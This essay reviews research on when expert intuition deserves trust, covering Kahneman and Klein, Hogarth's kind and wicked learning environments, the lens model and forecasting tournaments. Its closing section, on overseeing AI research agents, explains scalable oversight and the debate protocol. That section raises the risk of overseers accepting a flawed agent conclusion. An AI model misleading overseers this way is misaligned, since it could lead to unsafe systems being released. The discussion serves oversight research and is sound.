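Often, a formula can't replace the expert. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An overseer with a suspicious report about a new training method probably has none of these. The overseer still has to decide how seriously to take the feeling that something is wrong, and the strength of that feeling is little help.

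## The joint account: a predictable environment and a chance to learn it

If the strength of a feeling is a poor guide, an outsider needs other evidence. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment in which someone made a judgment and that person's history of learning how the environment works. An outsider can examine both even when the expert cannot explain the judgment.

Kahneman and Klein took years to agree on this. Kahneman disliked what he called "angry science", in which rivals attack each other's weakest arguments and concede nothing. He preferred adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to work out a joint answer. As he recalls in *Adversarial Collaboration* (2022), he invited Klein to look for the boundary between marvellous intuitions and flawed ones, and colleagues on both sides objected to their working together. In *Conversations With Kahneman*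 (2024), Klein dates the start to 2004. Each man tried to persuade the other and gave up, but they kept working together. A few years later, Klein arrived at Kahneman's apartment thinking they were close to a final draft. Kahneman opened the door and said, "I am feeling mischievous today", meaning he wanted to make major changes.

The paper appeared in 2009 with the subtitle *A Failure to Disagree*. Klein considers the subtitle somewhat misleading because he and Kahneman disagreed all the time, but they did agree on the conditions for trusting an intuition. They ran no new experiment and acknowledge that others, including the psychologists James Shanteau and Robin Hogarth, had anticipated many of their conclusions. Their agreement is still some evidence for these conditions, since each had spent a career collecting cases that were awkward for the other's view.

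### Why recognition needs two conditions

Kahneman and Klein both accepted Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. They therefore set two conditions for it: an environment of sufficiently high validity, meaning that it contains cues related to the answer, and an adequate chance to learn its regularities through practice and feedback. Without that chance, they write, a correct intuition could only be a lucky accident.

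The judge doesn't have to know what the cues are, but somebody must be able to specify them, at least in principle, as researchers eventually did with the cues the neonatal nurses used.

Kahneman and Klein call these conditions necessary for skilled intuition. They also expect people with enough talent to develop it eventually if the environment has valid cues and good feedback. Kahneman later spoke of three conditions, presumably because he counted practice and feedback separately.

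### Burning buildings, sick infants and stocks

Validity is a property of the task. In a high-validity environment, objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably shows some sign of it, and an infant with an infection probably changes in some way before the obvious symptoms appear. Kahneman and Klein therefore describe firefighting and medicine as fairly high-validity environments.

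The price of an individual stock is different. If public information showed that a stock was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed the price up, so the information would no longer be a useful cue. A trader may be as clever and hardworking as a fire commander but still have almost no useful cues to recognise.

It can be hard to know in advance whether an environment is valid. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' forecasts of political and economic events, nobody could be sure how the study would turn out. After 15 years it was clear that the experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They ask the reader to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very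 different, but nobody could have said how.

This argument relies heavily on the thought experiment. If experts and newspaper readers do equally badly, there may be no cues to find, or there may be cues that neither group has learned to use. Kahneman and Klein choose the first explanation because they think large historical events depend on too many small accidents.

An environment can be highly valid and still substantially uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. Suppose a poker player needs a heart on the last card to win, and nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. The chance of winning is about 20%. If staying in costs $10 and the pot already holds $100, staying in is the right decision even though it usually fails, because the player loses $10 four times out of five but gains $100 the other time, for an average profit of about $12.

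A good poker player recognises bets like this one and makes money over many hands, but nobody could assess that skill from a single hand. In other uncertain settings too, a single good or bad outcome does not show whether the intuition behind the judgment was skilled.

### How much practice, and what kind

The amount of practice people need varies widely. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, but a child needs far less practice to learn to recognise dogs. Practice does not have to be first-hand. Kahneman and Klein point out that an experienced fire commander has fought many fires and has probably imagined many more over years of thinking and talking about the job.

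Practice also needs rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly argue that people need immediate, accurate feedback to become experts, and that experience can provide it only when the task is predictable.

An environment can be predictable without giving anyone the chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Steel weakens predictably with heat, but the firefighters have never seen such a fire. Their experience of ordinary fires may still give them strong intuitions about it.

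Talent matters as well. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters could not find, although weaker players could appreciate them once someone explained them. Kahneman and Klein compare this to a puzzle that asks which word goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people get the answer quickly, but everyone can see that *sky* is correct. Kahneman and Klein argue that even creative intuitions come from finding valid patterns in memory, and that some people are much better at finding them.

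### Why confidence is not enough

According to a saying, true experts know when they don't know. Kahneman and Klein add that nonexperts certainly don't, even if they think they are experts.

Experts can be very good at noticing when a fire or a patient is unusual, yet very bad at noticing when their own judgment is unreliable. Kahneman and Klein think these are different abilities. An expert who senses an anomaly is detecting a break in a pattern in the outside world, which the expert has had plenty of practice observing. People do not seem to be skilled at detecting patterns in their own thinking that would show where a judgment came from.

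A record of success can mislead people too. If 1,000 investors pick stocks at random, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. Those investors will have had prompt and apparently clear feedback, all of it encouraging. Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people like these are prone to an illusion of skill, and that finance has many examples. Telling them from skilled investors takes a much longer record, or a reason to think the environment is valid.

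Even when both conditions are met, it is not safe to act on intuition without thinking. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should never act on a gut feeling without worrying about it, but should treat it as an important piece of data and then deliberately consider whether it makes sense in the situation. Kahneman agreed that people should not take intuitions at face value, but said that they have to follow them when there is no time for anything else.

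### Skilled at one task, unskilled at the next

Shanteau (1992) had already tried to explain in *Competence in experts* why researchers disagreed so much about experts. Decision researchers, Shanteau noted, had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. The two groups reached different conclusions because they had looked at different kinds of work.

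Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau looked for features of the work that separated the two groups:

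| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge human behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
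| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they can analyse it only subjectively |
| they can split the problem into parts | they cannot split it |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Predictability, repetition and feedback closely match Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Some of the other features may be results of expertise rather than causes. Decision aids, for example, are easier to build when experts understand their subject well. The list is therefore more useful for spotting doubtful cases than for explaining them.

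Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be very good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company, but much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Their source for this example was a personal communication from Shanteau, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show the size of the difference.

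Weather forecasting is a better-documented example. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart and colleagues (1997) found that forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately, largely agreed with one another, and did better than a forecasting model then in operational use. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with hail, which forecasters predict less successfully. The same forecaster, with the same training and instruments, may deserve a lot of trust about tomorrow's temperature but much less about hail.

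Klein and Kahneman had different cases in mind when they wrote about fractionated expertise. Klein thought of experts who do the same job every day and occasionally meet an unfamiliar situation, such as a doctor whose patient fits no known category. He considered the ability to recognise such a case a mark of real expertise. Kahneman was more interested in people who use their knowledge for a purpose it does not suit. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well, but this skill does not help in deciding whether its stock is underpriced, because other investors may have made the same judgment already.

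Feedback can make this sort of mistake more likely. A psychotherapist learns quickly how a patient responds during a session, but feedback on how the patient is doing years later is sparse, late and ambiguous. The therapist may become justifiably confident about short-term reactions and then feel just as confident about long-term outcomes.

Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgments outside their field, and a structural engineer knows when to consult a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Their suggestion is based mostly on an impression of the people Klein had studied. If it is right, experts are worst at seeing the limits of their skill, and so most likely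 to exceed them, in professions where feedback is poor.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for detecting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed the tongue was the best place to look for signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving his opinion. His predictions of typhoid were always right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

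*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells this story, which Hogarth had used in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback from his patients' illnesses. But he was causing the outcomes he predicted, so each new case strengthened a false belief.

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish between the setting where people learn something and the setting where they use it. A learning environment is kind if the two match and wicked if they systematically differ. They illustrate six possible relationships between the settings with the example of a personnel manager who has used a test to select employees and now uses it to predict how new candidates will perform.

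| | Past experience and new cases | The manager and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | They match exactly. | Test scores predict performance perfectly. |
| Kind | They match except for random error. | Scores predict performance, but imperfectly. |
| Wicked | Experience leaves out some of the cases. | The company never hired anyone with a score below 10, so the manager has not seen how such people perform. |
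| Wicked | Experience includes cases that no longer occur. | The local university has lowered its admission standards and the best-qualified candidates no longer apply, but the manager does not know this. |
| Wicked | They overlap only partly, for systematic reasons. | The people the company hired had excellent mentors, which improved their performance and made the test look better than it was. |
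| Wicked | They have nothing in common. | The manager judges candidates by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance. |

If a kind environment has a lot of random error, predictions in it may be less accurate than in some wicked environments. But more experience usually helps people see through random error, whereas a manager who never hires low scorers could look at another 1,000 employees without learning anything about low scorers.

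The kindness of an environment is therefore different from its validity. A stock trader sees accurate prices every day, but hardly any cues that predict them. A hiring test might predict performance very well, but the manager who uses it learns from an unrepresentative sample of people. An expert needs both useful cues and experience from which to learn how useful they are.

According to Hogarth and colleagues, people tend to assume that their past experience matches the case in front of them. This assumption takes little effort, and even someone who knows their experience is incomplete may not know how to correct for it. People can also make their own experience incomplete. For example, a manager who abandons a new process after a bad result will never find out whether the result was just bad luck.

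One remedy is to build a kind environment. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes of a chance process one after another. The participants then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. This approach requires someone who already understands the process well enough to simulate it, and for the problems experts face, there is often no such person.

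### Putting numbers on the conditions

Researchers can measure some of these ideas with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. If a doctor estimates how ill 100 patients are from five test results, for example, a researcher can fit one formula that predicts the patients' actual condition from the tests and another that predicts the doctor's estimates. The lens model equation combines them:

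accuracy = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the other terms as follows:

- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues tracks the outcomes.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the same cues tracks the judgments.
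- *G* is the match between the two formulas, measured as the correlation between their predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and the judgments that the formulas leave unexplained. It can be above zero if the judge uses a real cue that the researcher left out, or combines cues in a useful way that a weighted sum cannot capture.

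A judge who weighs the cues well and applies them consistently, but has no extra knowledge, might have *G* and *R*ₛ of 0.9 and *C* of zero. If *R*ₑ is 0.9, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If *R*ₑ is only 0.3, accuracy with the same skill falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.24. Even a perfect judge, with *G* and *R*ₛ both equal to 1, could not do better than 0.3 in the second environment.

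Extra knowledge can raise this limit. If *C* is 0.2 and everything else stays the same, accuracy rises from 0.73 to 0.77 in the predictable environment and from 0.24 to 0.33 in the unpredictable one. *R*ₑ covers only the cues the researcher measured, so a low value may mean the environment is unpredictable or the researcher missed useful cues. Before anyone had interviewed the neonatal nurses, a formula based on textbook signs would have left out some of the cues the nurses used.

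Karelaia and Hogarth used the equation to combine five decades of research. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. The figures given here come from the more detailed 2007 working paper, which covers a slightly different set of 259 environments from 78 papers. On average, accuracy was 0.55, *R*ₑ was 0.79, *R*ₛ was 0.80 and *G* was 0.81.

In both versions, people did their part of the task about equally well in noisy and predictable environments. In the working paper, *R*ₑ had almost no correlation with either *G* or *R*ₛ. This suggests that an unpredictable environment lowers accuracy mainly by limiting how accurate anyone can be, and does not necessarily stop people from learning which cues matter. But most of the data came from laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues. In field studies, people were noticeably more consistent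 when the environment was more predictable (the correlation between *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ was 0.52).

The findings on feedback fit less well with Kahneman and Klein's account. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment improved their performance. Information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, helped more. The learning experiments lasted only about 100 trials on average, far fewer than the judgments a nurse makes over a career. Earlier research had also found that outcomes could help people learn simple tasks, but not complex, uncertain ones. An outcome is harder to learn from when it depends on many cues and a lot of chance.

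Experts were no more accurate than novices overall. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent but did not weigh the cues any better. The average *C* was 0.17 in environments with experts and 0.03 in those with novices, so the experts may have been using information that the researchers had not included. These averages are rough. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out that earlier analyses of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, which may have biased their estimates.

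### Two opposite cases for using an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein think that algorithms clearly outperform people when validity is either very low or very high. Validity was very low in many of the studies that compared clinicians with formulas. It is also very low in loan approval, because few borrowers default and it is hard to tell which ones will. Algorithms have largely taken over this work from loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein consider the results faster, cheaper and fairer.

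When validity is very high, people may know exactly what to do but occasionally stop paying attention, which an automatic airport train does not do. When validity is neither very high nor very low, an expert who notices cues that are hard to measure has a better chance of competing with a formula.

In the lens model, a formula that copies a judge's weights is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. For the judge in the earlier example, the formula would score 0.81 instead of 0.73 in the predictable environment, and 0.27 instead of 0.24 in the unpredictable one. Consistency alone therefore produces a larger gain when the environment is predictable, and Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern in their data. An algorithm can have a large advantage in an unpredictable environment only if it also finds better weights than the judge, or if the judge becomes less consistent there,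 as people in the field studies seemed to do.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 35 studies of tasks that resembled real decisions, excluding any that gave the judges feedback or a chance to learn. They also found that formulas modelled on the judges' own judgments were more accurate than the judges. They found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on whether the judge was an expert, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth had found that it was smaller over more experienced people.

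Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep supervising algorithms in case conditions change. This is difficult because people tend to become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a problem known as automation bias.

### What they still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. They describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail, while Klein enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules that led to stupid mistakes. When an organisation resisted a formal decision procedure, Kahneman usually saw the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the procedure.

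Kahneman and Klein also gave different advice about cases in the middle. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that most corporate decisions do not have high validity but have enough structure for executives' intuitions to be worth hearing. Kahneman was warier of experts' intuitions unless the experts had dealt with the same kind of problem many times, as a surgeon has with a familiar operation.

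They disagreed about checklists for a similar reason. Klein was happy for pilots to use them before take-off, but thought they were less helpful in complex, ambiguous situations. A checklist might specify what to do if a certain condition holds, but it takes expertise to judge whether the condition holds. Kahneman thought checklists were most necessary in those situations, because they could make people less overconfident. His checklists would cover how a decision is made, with questions such as where each number came from and whether several reports relied on the same source.

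Kahneman and Klein did agree on one procedure, the premortem, which Klein had invented. A team that is about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts people might otherwise suppress. Kahneman guessed that a premortem would seldom make a team abandon its plan but would usually improve it.

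Kahneman and Klein never agreed on when people making a decision should listen to their intuition. Kahneman wanted them to wait as long as possible. If executives considering an acquisition name a price too early, for example, that number will influence them more than it should. Klein thought that experienced people need their first impressions to decide which information is relevant, and that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

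## Disputes over the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition can develop only where there are valid cues to learn. But their main evidence for calling long-term political forecasting impossible was that the experts Philip Tetlock studied had been bad at it. If the failure of experts proves that an environment has no valid cues, the rule that experts fail in such environments can never be proved wrong.

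### Did the experts fail, or was there nothing to learn?

This circularity does not affect all of their examples. Their views on stock prices and burning buildings rest on reasoning about how markets and fires work, not on how well traders and firefighters perform. For political forecasts, they offer only the experts' record and a thought experiment about Hitler, Stalin and Mao, so the experts may have failed because they relied on the wrong cues or never had clear feedback.

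One reply is to estimate validity from the best performance of any method, including formulas, teams and machines. If any method predicts the outcomes reliably, the environment must contain cues, and a group that does worse has failed to use them. This estimate is only a minimum, because someone may later find a better method. The best performer may also have been lucky, so its success is weak evidence of validity unless it continues.

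Tetlock's study (2005) was weaker evidence that political events are impossible to forecast than Kahneman and Klein suggested. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, point out that the study mostly covered the next one to five years and had no data on whether longer forecasts were futile. The experts struggled to beat people from other fields, but those people were highly educated generalists. This suggests that specialist knowledge added little, but it does not show that nobody could forecast the outcomes.

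US intelligence agencies later sponsored forecasting tournaments, which were won by the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project grouped its best performers each year into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics, whereas it should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky.

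Researchers usually measure such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an estimate that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. AI Impacts takes such figures to mean a Brier score lower by that percentage.

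An estimate of these questions' validity based on the analysts' performance would have been too low. However, the tournaments used short-range questions, so they do not settle whether long-term forecasting is possible. They also show that cues exist, but not that people can use them intuitively. Superforecasters discussed their reasons with teammates, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* credits this with helping teams avoid biases.

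### Forecasts for the next 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, some forecasters in Tetlock's original project also looked much further ahead, estimating the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all these forecasts. The Brier scores and error rates below combine the three time periods.

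| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters, while the small difference on borders could easily be due to chance. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example with hindsight, but they think the pattern of forecasts suggests that many of the specialists reasoned the same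 way. They think a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it feels its existence is under threat, might reproduce most of that reasoning. If so, the specialists were using cues that other people can specify.

The border forecasts are just as relevant to the circularity objection. Specialists did no better than generalists, a pattern that Kahneman and Klein took as a sign of an unpredictable environment. Yet both groups beat a formula that gave every case the same probability, even though that probability was the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1997. The environment therefore contained cues that both groups could use.

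This is still a small study, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and two of them count twice in the table because both groups made forecasts about them. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a placid period. The nuclear specialists also put the probability of nuclear war over 25 years at 11%, against 18% for the others. The specialists look better because there was no war, but they would have looked worse if one had broken out in the first decade.

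Even so, given these results, "impossible" is too strong a word for long-term political forecasting in general. Kahneman and Klein's thought experiment concerns the course of a whole century, and forecasting whether a country with a weapons programme will test a bomb is a much narrower task. Tetlock and colleagues suggest it may be easier than forecasting borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders change.

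They also recognise that neither side is easy to prove wrong, because sceptics can dismiss any successful forecast as luck and optimists can blame any failure on poor training or rushed conditions. They propose that both sides bet in advance on what a study will find. For example, sceptics might predict that expertise makes no difference beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while optimists predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4, which differs from the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin, but from the optimists' prediction by only 1.3 times theirs. These bets are hypothetical and came after the results, so they prove nothing about this study, but real bets made in advance would make a claim about validity testable.

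### When people and machines do equally well

AI systems offer another way to estimate validity. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

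After a similarly close result in the spring, Metaculus warned that failing to find a difference does not prove that two teams are equally good. The spring questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all had answers within about five months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a comparable result on the institute's own benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that some of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be settled from existing databases and are nothing like the new geopolitical problems its clients ask about. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant here because good performance on one set of questions does not show how predictable a different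 set is.

When people and machines do equally well, both may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or both may be relying on the same news and missing the same cues. The bots' rapid improvement is a reason not to assume that the limit has been reached, since their performance in 2025 would have made these questions look much less predictable than they are.

Most long-term questions have no good forecasting record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. In such cases, it is more accurate to call the validity unknown than zero.

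### Does feedback have to be fast?

Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition requires rapid, unequivocal feedback, but they also count imagined fires as practice for fire commanders. An imagined fire behaves as the commander expects, so someone with a wrong idea of how fire spreads could rehearse the mistake for years. Imagination is probably more useful when it draws on colleagues' stories about real fires, because colleagues know how those fires ended.

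Simulators can correct mistakes that imagination cannot. In the experiments that Hogarth and colleagues describe, people who watched simulated outcomes gave accurate answers and were confident in them. Tetlock and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulations of battlefields or financial markets, because real history happens only once. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year from 1997 to 2022, the chance of avoiding war for all 25 years would still have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The absence of war is therefore weak evidence about whether the risk was 5% or much lower.

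A simulation could run those 25 years thousands of times. But if its designers are wrong about how wars start, its rapid and unequivocal feedback will teach trainees the same mistake.

Studying past cases is another way to speed up feedback. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a business publication, argues that people can build better learning environments for themselves. In a later discussion of the essay, its author mentions hedge funds that use case studies to compress a decade of investment decisions into an hour. The learner has to make a judgment before seeing what happened, or the outcome will seem obvious. The choice of cases matters too. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of journalists who look for the causes of business success by studying only successful businesses. Such journalists never discover how many failed businesses did the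 same things.

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for exercises that target a particular weakness and let the learner see and correct mistakes. For example, a chess player can cover up the moves of a master's game, choose a move at each turn, and compare it with what the master played. The feedback takes seconds, but it shows only what an expert did, not whether the move was best. This is acceptable in chess because masters have proved their skill by winning. In a field where the recognised experts are not skilled, students who practised this way would learn the experts' mistakes.

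These methods all replace slow feedback from real work with fast feedback from something else. Slow feedback may sometimes be enough. Tournament forecasters can wait months for an answer, but they have recorded an exact probability, and the question has a clear result. Commoncog likewise recommends that people write down important decisions when they make them and review them once they know the outcome. Delay does the most harm when people forget what they thought or cannot tell which decision caused the result.

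Fast feedback does not guarantee learning either. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, telling people the outcome after every judgment did not improve their performance, at least in short experiments. But none of these sources tested whether slow, well-recorded feedback produces good intuition. Forecasters can use such feedback to improve a deliberate method, and Commoncog gives examples but does not measure how well people judge after using its advice.

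### Messy subjects with good feedback

The Commoncog essay also separates two problems that people often confuse. In an ill-structured domain, the same concept looks very different from case to case. Two heart attacks may have little in common, whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation never changes. Whether the learning environment is kind or wicked is a separate matter. Commoncog's author gives examples that fit all four combinations:

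| | Kind learning environment | Wicked learning environment |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured | School mathematics with prompt, accurate marking | School mathematics with random marks that arrive two months later |
| Ill-structured | Surgery, where the surgeon sees a fatal mistake during the operation or soon after | Emergency medicine, where doctors hand patients over and rarely learn what happened to them |

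The example of the emergency doctors comes from Hogarth. Commoncog suggests that a hospital could improve the doctors' learning environment by sending them the outcomes of their cases and giving them time to review those outcomes. Medicine would be as varied as before, but the doctors could find out which of their judgments were right.

Surgery may not be as kind a learning environment as the example implies. Surgeons learn quickly if a patient dies on the operating table, but they may never find out whether a patient would have recovered without an operation. The same job can provide good feedback on one judgment and almost none on another.

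The distinction is sound, but it helps only with Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Commoncog proposes decision journals and case studies as ways to reduce the wickedness of stock picking, but a journal can't create useful cues where there are hardly any. A good journal might still help an investor by showing that there was no skill to develop.

### Why the baseball scouts got it wrong

Kahneman and Klein expect that sufficiently talented people will eventually become skilled in an environment with valid cues and good feedback. Their own example of baseball scouts and managers, from Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003), seems to contradict this. Despite their experience, the scouts in effect judged whether someone looked like a good player.

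Feedback that was worse than it seems could explain the scouts' mistakes without contradicting the two conditions. A scout who recommends a teenager may wait years to see him play at the top level. The scout also learns less about players the club rejected, and those it signed improve partly because of its coaching. This explanation is less convincing for managers, who watch their own players all season. It also becomes circular if researchers infer that the feedback was poor just because the experts were unskilled.

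To avoid this, they would need to assess the feedback before looking at the experts' accuracy. Hogarth's checklist, which Commoncog reproduces, includes suitable questions, such as whether the feedback was clear, how soon it arrived, whether the judge's own actions could have influenced the result, and how much luck mattered.

Another explanation is that some valid cues are too small to notice by watching. Suppose one batter gets a hit in 30% of attempts and another in 27.5%. With four attempts each a game, the better batter gets one extra hit every ten games. That difference could matter a lot to a team over a season and is easy to find in the statistics, but a spectator would hardly see it, whereas a player's build is obvious immediately. If this explanation is right, baseball is a valid environment for a formula but much less so for a person in the stands.

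The example of the scouts is an anecdote from a journalist's book, so it does not show how common such failures are. The company-buying game is better evidence, because few of the students who played it found the best strategy despite complete and immediate feedback. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a kind learning environment as necessary but not sufficient for accurate intuition. People in such an environment may still combine the information badly, for instance by adding quantities they should multiply.

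### Talent and the kind of practice

Kahneman and Klein list other influences on how quickly people become skilled, including the type of practice, motivation and how well people regulate their own learning. They also consider talent important, but it can become another way to explain away cases that don't fit the theory. If the only evidence that people lacked talent is that they never became skilled, the claim that talented people will eventually become skilled predicts nothing.

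Forecasting tournaments provide some independent evidence. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which training improved short-range forecasting by 8% to 12%, while selecting superforecasters improved it by 25% to 40%. This suggests that selecting people matters more than training them. The comparison does not separate talent from effort, because the best forecasters may also have worked hardest. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

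### A more careful wording

The requirement for valid cues still holds despite these disputes, because without such cues a judge could only beat someone who knows just the base rate by luck. But the judge must be able to notice the cues, and validity has to be assessed for a particular question over a particular period, not for a whole field such as politics. Success by any method is evidence that valid cues exist, and the failure of one group of experts is only weak evidence against this.

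The requirement for rapid feedback needs more revision. People need to practise on cases like the ones they will face later, and to find out clearly whether each judgment was right. Fast feedback makes this easier, and when real work does not provide it, simulations and past cases sometimes can.

Meeting both conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it. A more careful version of Kahneman and Klein's rule would therefore be that an intuition deserves trust when there are cues the judge could have learned, the judge has had good practice at learning them, and the judge has done better on similar questions than luck or a simple rule would. Without a record of those results, the first two conditions are a reason to take the intuition seriously, but we can't tell from them how often it will be right.

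## Three views on when an overseer may accept an unexplained judgment

An overseer often has no record of past judgments on the question at hand. This is a particular problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, but if an overseer wrongly accepts an agent's conclusion, a company could release a dangerous system believing it is safe.

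Some researchers want to split hard questions until people can answer the pieces reliably. Others would rely on human judgment wherever an experiment or a proof can expose its mistakes. A more pessimistic group expects human judgment to fail on the questions that matter most. These groups overlap. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has worked on both splitting questions and the case for pessimism.

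### One answer out of ten thousand

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgment. Ought's factored cognition was one such scheme. Debate and amplification are two others, and both depend on people to answer the simplest questions a problem is broken into.

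In a debate, an AI system called Alice defends an answer and another called Bob attacks it. Suppose Alice claims that a new training method works and supports this with ten smaller claims. Bob picks the one most likely to be false, and Alice supports that one with ten more. After four rounds they reach a claim that a person can judge directly, such as that two charts show the same training runs. The full tree of claims has 10,000 at the bottom, but the person judges only this one, and Bob wins if it is false.

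If the smaller claims together imply the larger one, a false conclusion must rest on at least one false claim, and Bob can win by finding it. He has nothing to find if everything Alice said is true, so training both systems to win should push Alice towards answers that withstand criticism. The overseer never has to understand the whole argument, and each debate needs so few human answers that a panel of experts could spend a week on one answer.

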